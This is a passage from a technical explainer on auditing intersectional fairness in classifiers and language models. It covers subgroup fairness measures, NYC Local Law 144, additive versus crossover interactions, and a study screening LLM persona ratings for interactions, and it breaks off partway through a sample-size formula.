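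The researchers tested their method on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Auditor could define groups by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, mostly about race. After about 8,000 rounds, most runs had roughly settled. At one extreme, the mixture had an error rate of 12% and a weighted gap in false positives of 0.025. At the other, it had an error rate of 21%, and a regression could find no gap in the training data. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time, so removing the measured gap roughly halved the model's advantage over that baseline.

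A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it this way. It can still use the Auditor, which needs only a list of decisions with each person's protected attributes, plus the correct answers if the test measures false positives.

### Ratios between subgroups

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, leave out the weight and compare subgroups by ratio. A model is *$\epsilon$-differentially fair* if, for every outcome $y$ and any two subgroups $s$ and $t$,

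$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid s)}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid t)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

The smallest $\epsilon$ that works is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. In the table, that ratio is 60/40, so $\epsilon$ is 0.405. This exceeds 0.223, the value that corresponds to the four-fifths rule.

The definition is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it covers every outcome, including rejection. In an example by Foulds and colleagues, a university admits 93% of one subgroup and 69% of another. If only admissions counted, $\epsilon$ would be 0.30. But the university rejects 7% of the first subgroup and 31% of the second, and because the second rate is 4.5 times the first, $\epsilon$ rises to 1.51.

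A bound on the subgroups also applies to the larger groups that they make up. The rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, White women and so on, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. In the university example, $\epsilon$ is 0.23 for gender alone and 0.87 for race alone, both below the 1.51 for gender and race combined. The weighted gap, however, can be larger for a combined group than for any of its subgroups. In the table, Black men and White women each have a weighted gap of 0.025, but treated as one group they have a weighted gap of 0.05.

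Foulds and colleagues state a similar guarantee for conditions, that a university that is $\epsilon$-fair within every department is $\epsilon$-fair overall, but this holds only if the groups apply to the departments in the same proportions. In the earlier example of two jobs, men and women were shortlisted at equal rates within each job, so $\epsilon$ was zero in both, but the model shortlisted 52% of all men and 28% of all women, an overall $\epsilon$ of 0.62.

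Other measures look only at the extremes. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest subgroup value by the highest. *Max-min fairness*, which *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) traces to the philosopher John Rawls, aims to make the lowest value as high as possible and tolerates inequality above it. Here are all the measures for the shortlist:

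| Measure | Gender alone or race alone | Four subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weighted gap (Kearns and colleagues) | 0 | 0.025 |
| Differential fairness, $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0.405 |
| Lowest rate divided by highest | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lowest rate | 50% | 40% |

### Different summaries, different winners

Comparing four subgroups in pairs gives six gaps, and comparing ten gives 45. An auditor who wants a single score has to choose how to combine them. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) calls this method a *meta-metric* and finds that most work on subgroups uses the worst gap without considering alternatives.

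Take three models that each screen four equally large subgroups:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup rates | 40, 40, 60, 60% | 40, 60, 60, 60% | 40, 47, 53, 60% |
| Largest gap between two subgroups | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Average gap over the six pairs | 13.3 points | 10 points | 11 points |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | 10 points | 15 points | 10 points |
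| Pairs more than 5 points apart | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Pairs more than 15 points apart | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

A, B and C are equally unfair when judged by the largest gap. B is the fairest by the average gap, but it leaves one subgroup further behind the overall rate than A or C does. C is the worst if a gap of 5 points matters, but the best if only a gap of 15 points does.

The choice of meta-metric also affects which trained model ranks as fairest. Monnier and colleagues trained seven models on a standard set of US census records and compared true positive rates across ten subgroups by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one meta-metric. One ranked as the fairest when judged by its largest gap, but as the least fair by every meta-metric that counted gaps above a threshold. Some of this may be noise, because they estimated each rate by simple counting, which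 is unreliable in small subgroups.

They also drew 1,000 random sets of subgroup rates and ranked them by different meta-metrics. The rank correlations between meta-metrics ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. The choice of meta-metric therefore tends to matter more as an audit adds attributes.

Monnier and colleagues advise choosing the meta-metric to suit the harm. They suggest counting only large gaps for wrongful imprisonment and adding up all gaps for broad income inequality. This is sensible, but it makes it easy for a company to pick whichever score makes its product look best. Publishing the rate for every subgroup would let readers calculate their own scores.

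### Small groups go almost unprotected

The weight in Kearns and colleagues' definition lowers the standard for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection. A model could be wrong about every member of that group and right about everyone else and still pass.

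The General Motors layoffs show how weighting a disparity by group size can hide it. The St. Louis plant had at most 155 Black women among its 8,561 workers, or 1.8%. About 26% of all workers lost their jobs, compared with nearly all of the Black women. Weighted by Black women's share of the workforce, the gap is at most 0.013, which is below the highest tolerance Kearns and colleagues tried in their experiment, 0.029.

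Himmelreich and colleagues also object that the weight discourages auditors from collecting data. Suppose a model is right about 15% of the cases in one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007, and the model passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the auditor collects more data on the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the same model fails. An auditor could avoid this by using the group's share of the real applicant pool instead of its share of the data, but gaps for groups that are small in that pool would still get little weight.

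Weighting disparities by subgroup size helps account for the uncertainty in small subgroups, which remains if the weight is removed. Foulds and colleagues' ratio treats a subgroup of ten like a subgroup of ten thousand, but the smallest subgroups will often have the most extreme rates by chance alone. Foulds and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a small constant to each count. It is probably better to report the unweighted gap with its margin of error, so that readers can tell a small group with a large disparity from a small group with too little data.

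### Equality by making people worse off

If the model in the first table shortlisted 40% of every subgroup, it would satisfy both the weighted gap and differential fairness perfectly. But two subgroups would be worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call *levelling down*.

*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares the true positive rates of two models. The first has a rate of 50% for its worst-off group and 60% for its best-off group. The second has rates of 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but it is less fair by differential fairness ($\epsilon$ of 0.38, against 0.18 for the first).

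They found the same thing in practice when they tested four methods for making classifiers fairer. On a set of celebrity photographs, one method raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-off subgroup and from 36% to 39% for the worst-off. Its differential fairness score still improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, though the difference is within the margin of error. Such losses barely change overall accuracy when there are many subgroups, because most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off.

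Maheshwari and colleagues propose a score that combines the gap between groups with the performance of the worst-off group. The idea is good, but their printed formula reverses the gap, so that part of the score is at its least fair value when two groups do equally well. A simpler solution is to publish the lowest subgroup rate next to the gap, since making the model worse for the best-off group can't improve that rate. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether the model performs well enough for every group, rather than equally well.

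Levelling down is a danger with accuracy, because a developer can reduce accuracy for one group without helping anyone. It is less of a danger when an employer has a fixed number of interviews to give, because an interview that one applicant loses goes to another.

Equal selection rates can also preserve an existing imbalance. Kong imagines a philosophy department with 30 White men and three Black women among its applicants. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten White men and one Black woman. Kong argues that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the Black women because Black women are so scarce in the field. Her argument concerns what a university owes to people its field has excluded, which measures of subgroup gaps cannot determine.

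### Where to stop dividing

Kong's best-known objection is that subdividing has no natural end. She imagines a company that trains a hiring model on 25 years of records. The model favours White men over Asian women, so the company decides to equalise rates by race and gender. But the model also favours Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees over Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. It isn't obvious whether the company should protect the second group too.

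If auditors always divide groups further, each group eventually contains one person, and comparing individuals no longer has anything to do with racism or sexism. If they stop short of that, someone has to choose which groups count, which Kong calls fairness gerrymandering at a finer level. She is particularly critical of auditors who keep only the groups with enough data, because a group may be small in the data because of the discrimination it has faced.

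One reply is to use the attributes that the law protects. This list is finite, but it can still produce many subgroups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 in a fairly modest European example that includes gender, ethnicity, nationality and three yes-or-no attributes but leaves out age. Kong answers that legal protection often comes late, as it did for sexual orientation and gender identity. A system may also not record an attribute at all. She cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar who describes airport scanners that require the operator to press a button for "male" or "female". Either choice triggers an alarm. If nobody records a category, an auditor can't compare its false alarm rate with those of other categories.

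Kong is right that statistics can't decide which groups matter, but not every stopping point is arbitrary. An auditor can have good reasons to examine Black women before West Coast graduates, including the history of discrimination that Kong herself wants auditors to study. A list based on history will still miss disparities that nobody expected, and an automated search like the one Kearns and colleagues describe can find some of those. The two approaches work well together, as long as the auditor reports which subgroups were listed in advance and which the search found.

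### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on automated hiring tools makes one such choice for everyone. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The auditor calculates each category's *impact ratio* (its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate) separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Section 5-301, as published by American Legal Publishing, gives the example of Hispanic men compared with non-Hispanic Black women.

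For the shortlist at the start of this section, the audit would show a ratio of 1.00 for both sexes and both races. In the combined table, Black women and White men would have a ratio of 0.67. The audit would therefore reveal this gerrymandering, but it would miss cases involving age or disability, which the rule does not cover.

The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then justify the exclusion, and JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* notes that it must still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. This is a better compromise than weighting by size, because a reader can still calculate the missing ratio. Black women at the St. Louis plant would have fallen below the 2% line, but their numbers would have been public. However, the rule doesn't require auditors to leave small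 categories out, and the city's sample tables include categories with as few as four people, which is too few for a ratio to mean much.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports and 12 of the required notices. Most of the reports showed no breach of the four-fifths rule. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavorable audits, since a lawyer may consider it safer to break the law by not publishing an audit than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. If so, the published audits are weak evidence of how often hiring tools disadvantage particular subgroups.

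In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

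Illinois requires more than disclosure. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

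## Interaction: when a combination differs from the sum of its parts

A language model might shortlist few Black women because it marks down both women and Black applicants, so Black women are marked down twice. Or it might treat Black women differently from how it treats women or Black applicants in general. The table shows one shortlist of each kind, with equal numbers of applicants in each subgroup.

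| Shortlist | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Crossover | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The crossover shortlist is the gerrymandered one from the previous section. The additive shortlist has the same lowest rate, ratio of lowest to highest rate, and differential fairness. But in the additive shortlist, women trail men by 10 points, Black applicants trail White applicants by 10 points, and Black women trail White men by exactly 20, the sum of the two gaps. In the crossover shortlist, women and Black applicants are not behind on average, so the low rate for Black women comes entirely from the combination of race and gender.

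An *interaction* is the part of a subgroup's treatment that the sum of its single-attribute effects does not predict. With two attributes of two values each, it is the difference between two conditional gaps. Let $p$ be the shortlisting rate, with subscripts for Black women (BW), Black men (BM), White women (WW) and White men (WM). The interaction is

$$(p_{BW}-p_{BM})-(p_{WW}-p_{WM})$$

The first bracket is the gender gap among Black applicants, and the second is the gender gap among White applicants. In the additive shortlist, both gaps are −10 points, so the interaction is zero. In the crossover shortlist, the gaps are −20 and +20 points, so the interaction is −40 points.

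The formula also measures how far the actual rate for Black women is from an additive prediction. That prediction is the rate for White men, plus the change from White men to Black men, plus the change from White men to White women. For the crossover shortlist, it is 40 + 20 + 20 = 80%. The actual rate is 40%, which is 40 points lower.

Some auditors start from the overall average instead of from White men. The crossover interaction for Black women is then −10 points, because women, Black applicants and applicants overall all have a rate of 50%. In a table with four subgroups of equal size, this figure is always a quarter of the one calculated from White men. If one method shows an interaction, so does the other, but the sizes are not comparable.

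### The answer depends on the scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether the auditor subtracts rates or divides them.

| | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 0.75 |
| Black | 20% | 15% | −5 points | 0.75 |

On the ratio scale there is no interaction, because women of either race have three-quarters the chance of men of the same race. On the additive scale there is an interaction of 5 points. The additive prediction for Black women is 40 − 10 − 20 = 10%, but their actual rate is 15%, which is better than predicted but still the lowest of any group.

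Counting rejections instead changes the answer on the ratio scale. The rejection rates are 60% for White men, 70% for White women, 80% for Black men and 85% for Black women, so White women are 1.17 times as likely to be rejected as White men, and Black women are 1.06 times as likely as Black men. The additive interaction is still 5 points, but with the opposite sign.

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about when a combination differs from the sum of its parts. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, 0.67% for those only exposed to asbestos, and 4.50% for those with both risk factors. The risk with both is about 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts. But it is lower than multiplying them predicts, at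 about 41 times the baseline rather than about 53.

Whenever two factors both affect an outcome, they interact on the additive scale, the ratio scale, or both. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that merely saying an interaction exists on some scale is fairly uninteresting, since it means only that both factors matter. Crossover interactions are an exception. When the gender gap changes direction between races, as in the crossover shortlist, there is an interaction on both scales.

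VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales, and they insist on the additive one because it shows how many people are affected. If an employer with 100 applicants in each subgroup closed the gender gap in the last table, ten more White women and five more Black women would get interviews. That difference isn't visible in the ratios, which are equal. In practice, researchers mostly report whatever their software produces. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, tests interactions on a third scale, the ratio of odds. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies that VanderWeele and Knol cite, 61% assessed interaction, but only one study reported an additive measure.

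### Do measures of subgroup fairness detect interactions?

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, put this question to several existing measures. They distinguish *multiple* discrimination, in which two biases add up, from *intersectional* discrimination, which comes only from the combination, and *compounded* discrimination, which includes both. They then simulated loan decisions for five populations of 10,000 people, with these settings for the strength of each bias:

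| Population | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four measures to the decisions, including ratios between subgroups and the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues. Scores were highest for the compounded population, followed in order by the multiple, intersectional and single-axis populations. They conclude that the measures respond more strongly to added biases than to interactions.

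The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well. The populations differ in the amount of bias they contain as well as its type. A setting of 2.00 for the combination affects one subgroup in four, while settings of 0.85 and 0.90 for the separate attributes affect three, and the resulting amounts of bias aren't matched. The researchers also rescaled each measure so that its lowest score across the five populations became 0 and its highest became 1, so a score near zero for the unbiased population is partly a product of the rescaling.

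The intersectional population also doesn't fit the paper's own definition, which requires gender and race to have no average effect. If a bank approves 30% of Black women and 50% of everyone else, women average 40% and men 50%, so gender does have an average effect. Only a crossover pattern, in which the effect of gender reverses between races, can avoid an average effect.

Kanubala and Valera are right on the more important point, that the measures can't distinguish the two kinds of bias. Every measure rose when they strengthened either kind. The additive and crossover shortlists show this without a simulation, since their lowest rates and ratios are identical. These measures compare subgroups with each other or with the overall rate, but to find an interaction, an auditor has to compare a subgroup's rate with the rate predicted from its separate attributes.

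### The single-attribute rule

Many audits of language models use a simpler test, calling a subgroup's treatment intersectional if it is worse than the treatment associated with each of its attributes alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, call this the single-attribute criterion and argue that it counts additive effects as interaction. In the additive shortlist, for example, Black women are 20 points behind White men, while White women and Black men are each 10 points behind. The criterion would flag Black women, although their 20-point gap is the sum of the two 10-point gaps.

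Kanubala and Valera illustrate inseparable discrimination with an experiment in which women with Turkish names got fewer interviews than women with German-sounding names, and fewer still if they wore a headscarf. But one penalty for the name and another for the headscarf would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, a researcher would also need to know how employers treat women with German-sounding names who wear a headscarf.

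Rahul and colleagues count *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) among the audits that use the rule. It examines the explanations that models write for science students in India and the United States, and reports that testing attributes one at a time substantially underestimates the disparities. Such underestimation can occur without any interaction. In the additive shortlist, for example, an auditor who tests gender and race separately finds two gaps of 10 points but misses the combined gap of 20.

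The rule is even less reliable when a model's output consists of several numbers. Suppose a model rates people's anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. The two shifts are at right angles, so the distance between her ratings and the Hindu man's is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. This exceeds both 3 and 4, so the rule flags her even though there is no interaction.

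Rahul and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the shifts for two attribute values, each a list of changes in the model's scores, and let $\|u\|$ be the length of a shift. If there is no interaction, the subgroup's shift is $u_a+u_b$, and the rule flags it if and only if

$$u_a \cdot u_b > -\tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\|u_a\|^2, \|u_b\|^2\right)$$

The dot product on the left is positive when the shifts point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The condition holds because the squared length of the sum is $\|u_a\|^2+\|u_b\|^2+2\,u_a\cdot u_b$, which exceeds the longer shift's squared length exactly when the shorter shift's squared length plus $2\,u_a\cdot u_b$ is positive. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is −4.5, so the rule misfires. For two shifts of equal length, it misfires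 at any angle below 120 degrees.

At wider angles, the rule instead misses real interactions. Suppose being a woman raises the anxiety score by 3 points and being Muslim lowers it by 4, so the additive prediction for a Muslim woman is a change of −1. If the actual change is −3, the interaction is −2. The rule doesn't flag it because the combined change of 3 points is smaller than the 4-point change from being Muslim alone.

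### The additive screen

Rahul and colleagues replace the rule by comparing each subgroup directly with its additive prediction. They developed the method on 10,000 imaginary Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. A short scene introduces each persona. In one, a woman waits for a ferry, and the text mentions in passing that she is a young adult, lesbian, lower middle class, Hindu and from a Kamma family. A model then rates 82 statements about her, such as "This person is the life of the party". The statements come from five questionnaires on personality, anxiety and depression, and the researchers combine the ratings into nine scores.

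The attributes were assigned independently, except that religion had to be compatible with caste. In a real population, attributes such as caste and class are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The first step is a regression that gives every attribute value its own effect on each score and contains no interactions. Each of a persona's predicted scores is a constant plus the effects of its six attribute values. The regression uses all six attributes even when the auditor is interested in only two. If the Muslim women in the sample were poorer than average, the effect of poverty would appear as an interaction in a model with only gender and religion.

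The screen then computes each persona's *residual*, the difference between its actual and predicted scores. It averages the residuals of everyone in a subgroup, such as all Muslim women, and takes the length of that average, called the additive residual distance. This distance is near zero if the effects of the two attributes only add, and an interaction of a given size produces the same distance whichever scores it affects.

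Chance alone also produces some distance, so the researchers estimate how much to expect by building artificial data that keeps the single-attribute effects but removes the interactions. For each persona, they randomly either flip the sign of the residual or leave it unchanged, then add it back to the predicted score. Suppose an interaction puts all 100 personas in a subgroup 2 points above their predictions. After the flips, about half are 2 points above and half are 2 points below, so their average difference from the predictions is close to zero. Flipping changes the direction of random noise but not its size. The researchers repeat this procedure 2,000 times.

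The last step corrects for the number of comparisons. The search covers 738 pairs of attribute values, or cells, with at least 50 personas each, so a few will look unusual by chance. Because distances vary more in small cells, the researchers put all the distances on a common scale, then record the largest one in each artificial dataset. A cell in the real data counts as an interaction only if its scaled distance exceeds 95% of those maxima. The aim is a family-wise error rate of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of one or more false positives in the whole search.

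### Tests with a known answer

No one knows which interactions in a model's real answers are genuine, so Rahul and colleagues tested the methods on data where the true interactions were known. They made 150 datasets from the answers of three models by keeping the single-attribute effects and removing the interactions, so any interaction a method flagged was a false positive. Then they added interactions of known size and counted how many each method found.

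The audits that Rahul and colleagues cite use various statistical tests for their intersectional claims, but all of these tests show only whether identity matters at all. The researchers represented them with a test that compares the real data with shuffled data, in which each persona receives another persona's identities. Shuffling removes the single-attribute effects along with any interaction, so the result can be significant even when two biases merely add up. The researchers also ran the rule with their own sign-flipped data to separate this problem from the rule itself.

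| Method | False flags per dataset | Datasets with a false flag | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute rule, shuffled identities | 66.1 | 100% | 48% | 6% |
| Single-attribute rule, flipped signs | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% | 99% |
| Additive screen | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% | 99% |

Flipping signs eliminates the false alarms, but the repaired rule still misses most interactions because detection depends on their direction. When the researchers planted a moderate interaction that pushed a subgroup further along its existing shift, the repaired rule detected it 43% of the time and the screen 38%. When the same interaction was at right angles to the shift, the repaired rule never detected it, while the screen detected it 53% of the time. With nine scores, most directions are nearly at right angles to the shift.

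The 84% figure somewhat overstates the screen's performance, because the planted pattern copied one that the screen had already found in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair contest. When they instead planted five interactions in random cells, the screen found 95% of the large ones and about 50% of those half as large. The 8.7% is above the 5% target, but larger runs with five models gave between 2.6% and 7.0%.

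An ordinary regression that tests for an interaction on each score separately, with a standard correction for uneven noise, did nearly as well. It found 76% of the planted pattern, and 98% of its flags were correct. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using an additive baseline, and an auditor can get much of it with familiar software. The separate tests were better at finding an interaction confined to one of the 82 statements (97% against 53%), because the screen's single distance dilutes it, but only about half of their flags were correct.

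### Which combinations interact

Rahul and colleagues then applied the screen to 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families. On average it flagged 22 of the 738 cells, or 3.0%. The single-attribute rule with shuffled identities flagged 52, or 7.1%, and only about nine cells appeared on both lists. So the rule exaggerates the number of interactions and mostly identifies the wrong ones.

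The table gives the number of models in which the screen flagged the most consistent pairs, first for the 82 separate ratings and then for the nine combined scores.

| Pair | Separate ratings | Combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender person and queer | 13 | 13 |
| Transgender person and heterosexual | 13 | 13 |
| Man and queer | 12 | 12 |
| Man and heterosexual | 13 | 11 |
| Poor working class and heterosexual | 13 | 11 |
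| Ultra rich and heterosexual | 13 | 8 |
| Woman and heterosexual | 13 | 7 |
| Transgender person and poor working class | 13 | 7 |

Gender identity combined with sexual orientation makes up under 2% of the tested cells but a third of the flags on the combined scores. Not all of these flags are separate findings, because one strong interaction distorts the predictions for every other cell that shares an attribute with it. When the researchers added the cell for queer transgender people to the regression, the cell for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models. But the cell for queer transgender people remained significant in all 13 when they added the one for queer men.

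Models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict, and usually as more agreeable and less anxious. This may be because the labels overlap in meaning, so the second adds little to the effect of the first. The differences are small in practical terms. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, a typical model's score was 0.28 points below the additive prediction.

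Caste hardly appeared among the flagged cells, and no caste cell was flagged in more than four models. But the dataset has dozens of castes and communities, so these cells were small, and 47 combinations of caste and class had too few personas to test. The researchers therefore also ran a paired audit with four versions of each persona: a rich Brahmin, a poor working-class Brahmin, a rich Dalit and a poor working-class Dalit. Brahmins are at the top of the traditional caste hierarchy, and Dalits are the castes once called untouchable. The interaction is the effect of class among Dalits minus its effect among Brahmins, the same formula as for the shortlists.

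For comparison, they did the same with two small changes they expected to interact little, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class. The interaction of caste and class was clearly larger than the interaction between these changes in 12 of the 13 models, and typically more than four times its size. Models rated poor Dalits as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than expected from adding the effects of the two labels. A similar test confirmed the interaction for queer transgender people in all 13 models. An auditor relying on the broad search alone would have concluded that caste interacts little with other attributes.

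### What a flagged combination means

A rating scale can create an interaction by itself. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a hidden score of 2.2 that is reported as a whole number, with two attributes that each add 0.2. Either attribute alone raises the score to 2.4, which still rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The reported answer changes only for the combination, although the underlying effects are additive.

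Rounding made the screen raise false alarms in 20% of the test datasets, or arguably 40%. The lower figure excludes cells in which rounding alone creates a detectable interaction, but under the team's preregistered plan, flags in those cells count as false. The alternatives did worse, at 73% to 100%. Rounding alone created a detectable interaction in about three cells per dataset, compared with an average of 55 flagged cells in the models' real separate ratings. It is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but it could explain any one weak flag. When the researchers tested five models on a fresh sample of personas, only about half of the flagged cells were significant again.

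The same arithmetic is a problem for HInter, a published tool that reports a hidden bias when changing two identity words together alters the answer but changing either word alone does not. Rahul and colleagues found that HInter flagged nearly every statement in simulated data with no interaction.

Some personas are contradictory, such as a man described as lesbian, and others are odd, such as a child with a stated sexual orientation. The researchers kept them to estimate every cell. The screen flagged lesbian men in 11 models on the separate ratings, possibly only because the description is confusing. None of the top three pairs in the table is contradictory in this way.

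The direction of an interaction depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With the original wording, queer transgender personas were less anxious than predicted in 10 of 13 models. The researchers then tested 12 models with the original wording and two new ones on a smaller set of personas. This result appeared in seven models with the original wording, but in only five with one new wording and one with the other. In most models, at least two of four key combinations of gender identity and orientation still showed an interaction. A claim that two identities make each other worse, or cancel out, therefore needs to be tested with more than one wording.

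A flag also doesn't establish harm, because the models only estimated how a described person would fill in a questionnaire and made no decisions about jobs or loans. Being rated more conscientious than predicted might even help a person. All 13 models are fairly small, and the researchers had them answer with a single number and no reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

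### When models drop an identity

Most cells in that audit were close to their additive predictions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found almost the reverse in a different task. Some researchers now ask language models to answer surveys in place of real people. A model might be asked to answer as a Black Republican, for example, because a typical survey reaches only about thirty of them. The study compared such answers from eight models with those that real respondents gave to the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021.

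The effects of identity in the real subgroups were close to additive. For example, the views of Black Republicans differ from the public's by roughly the sum of how Black respondents differ and how Republicans differ. In the best fit, each identity had a typical weight of 0.95, where 1 is perfect addition.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the models' errors to study how they combined identities. A model makes different characteristic mistakes when it answers as a Black person than when it answers as a Republican. If it used both identities to answer as a Black Republican, both sets of mistakes should appear. For GPT-4o-mini, the mistakes from one identity explained the combined identity's mistakes better than the sum of both sets did in 78% of comparisons. A model that added the two perfectly would have scored about 40% by chance, and one that dropped an identity completely would have scored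 84%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79% and 78%. The models also dropped race and religion more often than the real data justified, although these were the strongest influences on real opinions.

The two studies can both be right. Every persona in the Indian audit has six identities, so the measured effect of being Muslim already reflects any weakening by the five other labels. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare prompts that give one identity with prompts that give two or three. Each label could have less effect on a model as the list grows, while the weakened effects still add up. If so, an audit that compares one identity with two may find interactions that an audit that always gives six does not. Such an interaction may also mean that one identity had no effect on the model's output, which is a different fault from bias against the combination.

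### Harm without interaction

One objection to searching for interactions is that biases that simply add together can harm people just as much. In the additive shortlist, Black women have a 40% chance and White men have a 60% chance, even though the interaction is zero. In the table with rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 15%, the additive interaction favours Black women, but they are still the least likely to get an interview.

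Social scientists who study health make the same point. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) distinguish interaction in a regression from interaction in the theory of intersectionality, which concerns how systems such as racism and sexism work together. A regression measures the effect of people's experiences on one outcome. Black women may face treatment that no one else faces, yet a regression on blood sugar may show no significant interaction. They write that failure to find one "neither proves nor disproves the existence of intersectional experiences". *Understanding unequal ageing* describes additive effects as layers of disadvantage. It notes that a working-class Black woman of 55 typically has much worse health than a middle-class White man of 25, and that such differences are mostly additive.

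The reply is correct, so a test for interactions can't serve as a test of fairness. Rahul and colleagues accept this and say that their screen does not show that an unflagged cell is free of harm. Crenshaw's account also included additive discrimination, where the combined harm equals the sum of its parts, and an audit that reported only interactions would omit it.

But the distinction still matters for correcting the model. In the additive shortlist, removing the 10-point penalty for women and the 10-point penalty for Black applicants brings all four subgroups to 60%. In the crossover shortlist, neither group has an average penalty to remove, so Black women stay at 40%.

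## Statistical evidence for small groups

The shortlisting rates in the examples so far were exact. In a real audit, the auditor estimates each rate from a limited number of cases, and each added attribute divides those cases among more subgroups.

In the European example of Himmelreich and colleagues, only six attributes produce 2,592 subgroups. Three of the attributes have two values each, and the others are gender (three values), ethnic background (nine) and nationality (twelve), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12. Adding age in five bands would raise the number to 12,960.

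In real data, combining only a few attributes can leave very small subgroups. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted the people in each subgroup of a standard set of US census records. When the records are divided by gender alone, the smaller group has 9,216 people. Dividing by nationality as well (American or not) leaves 963 in the smallest subgroup, and adding race leaves five.

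### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points between two subgroups whose shortlisting rates are both near 50%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. This second figure is the *power* of the test. The number of independent cases needed in each subgroup is

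$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

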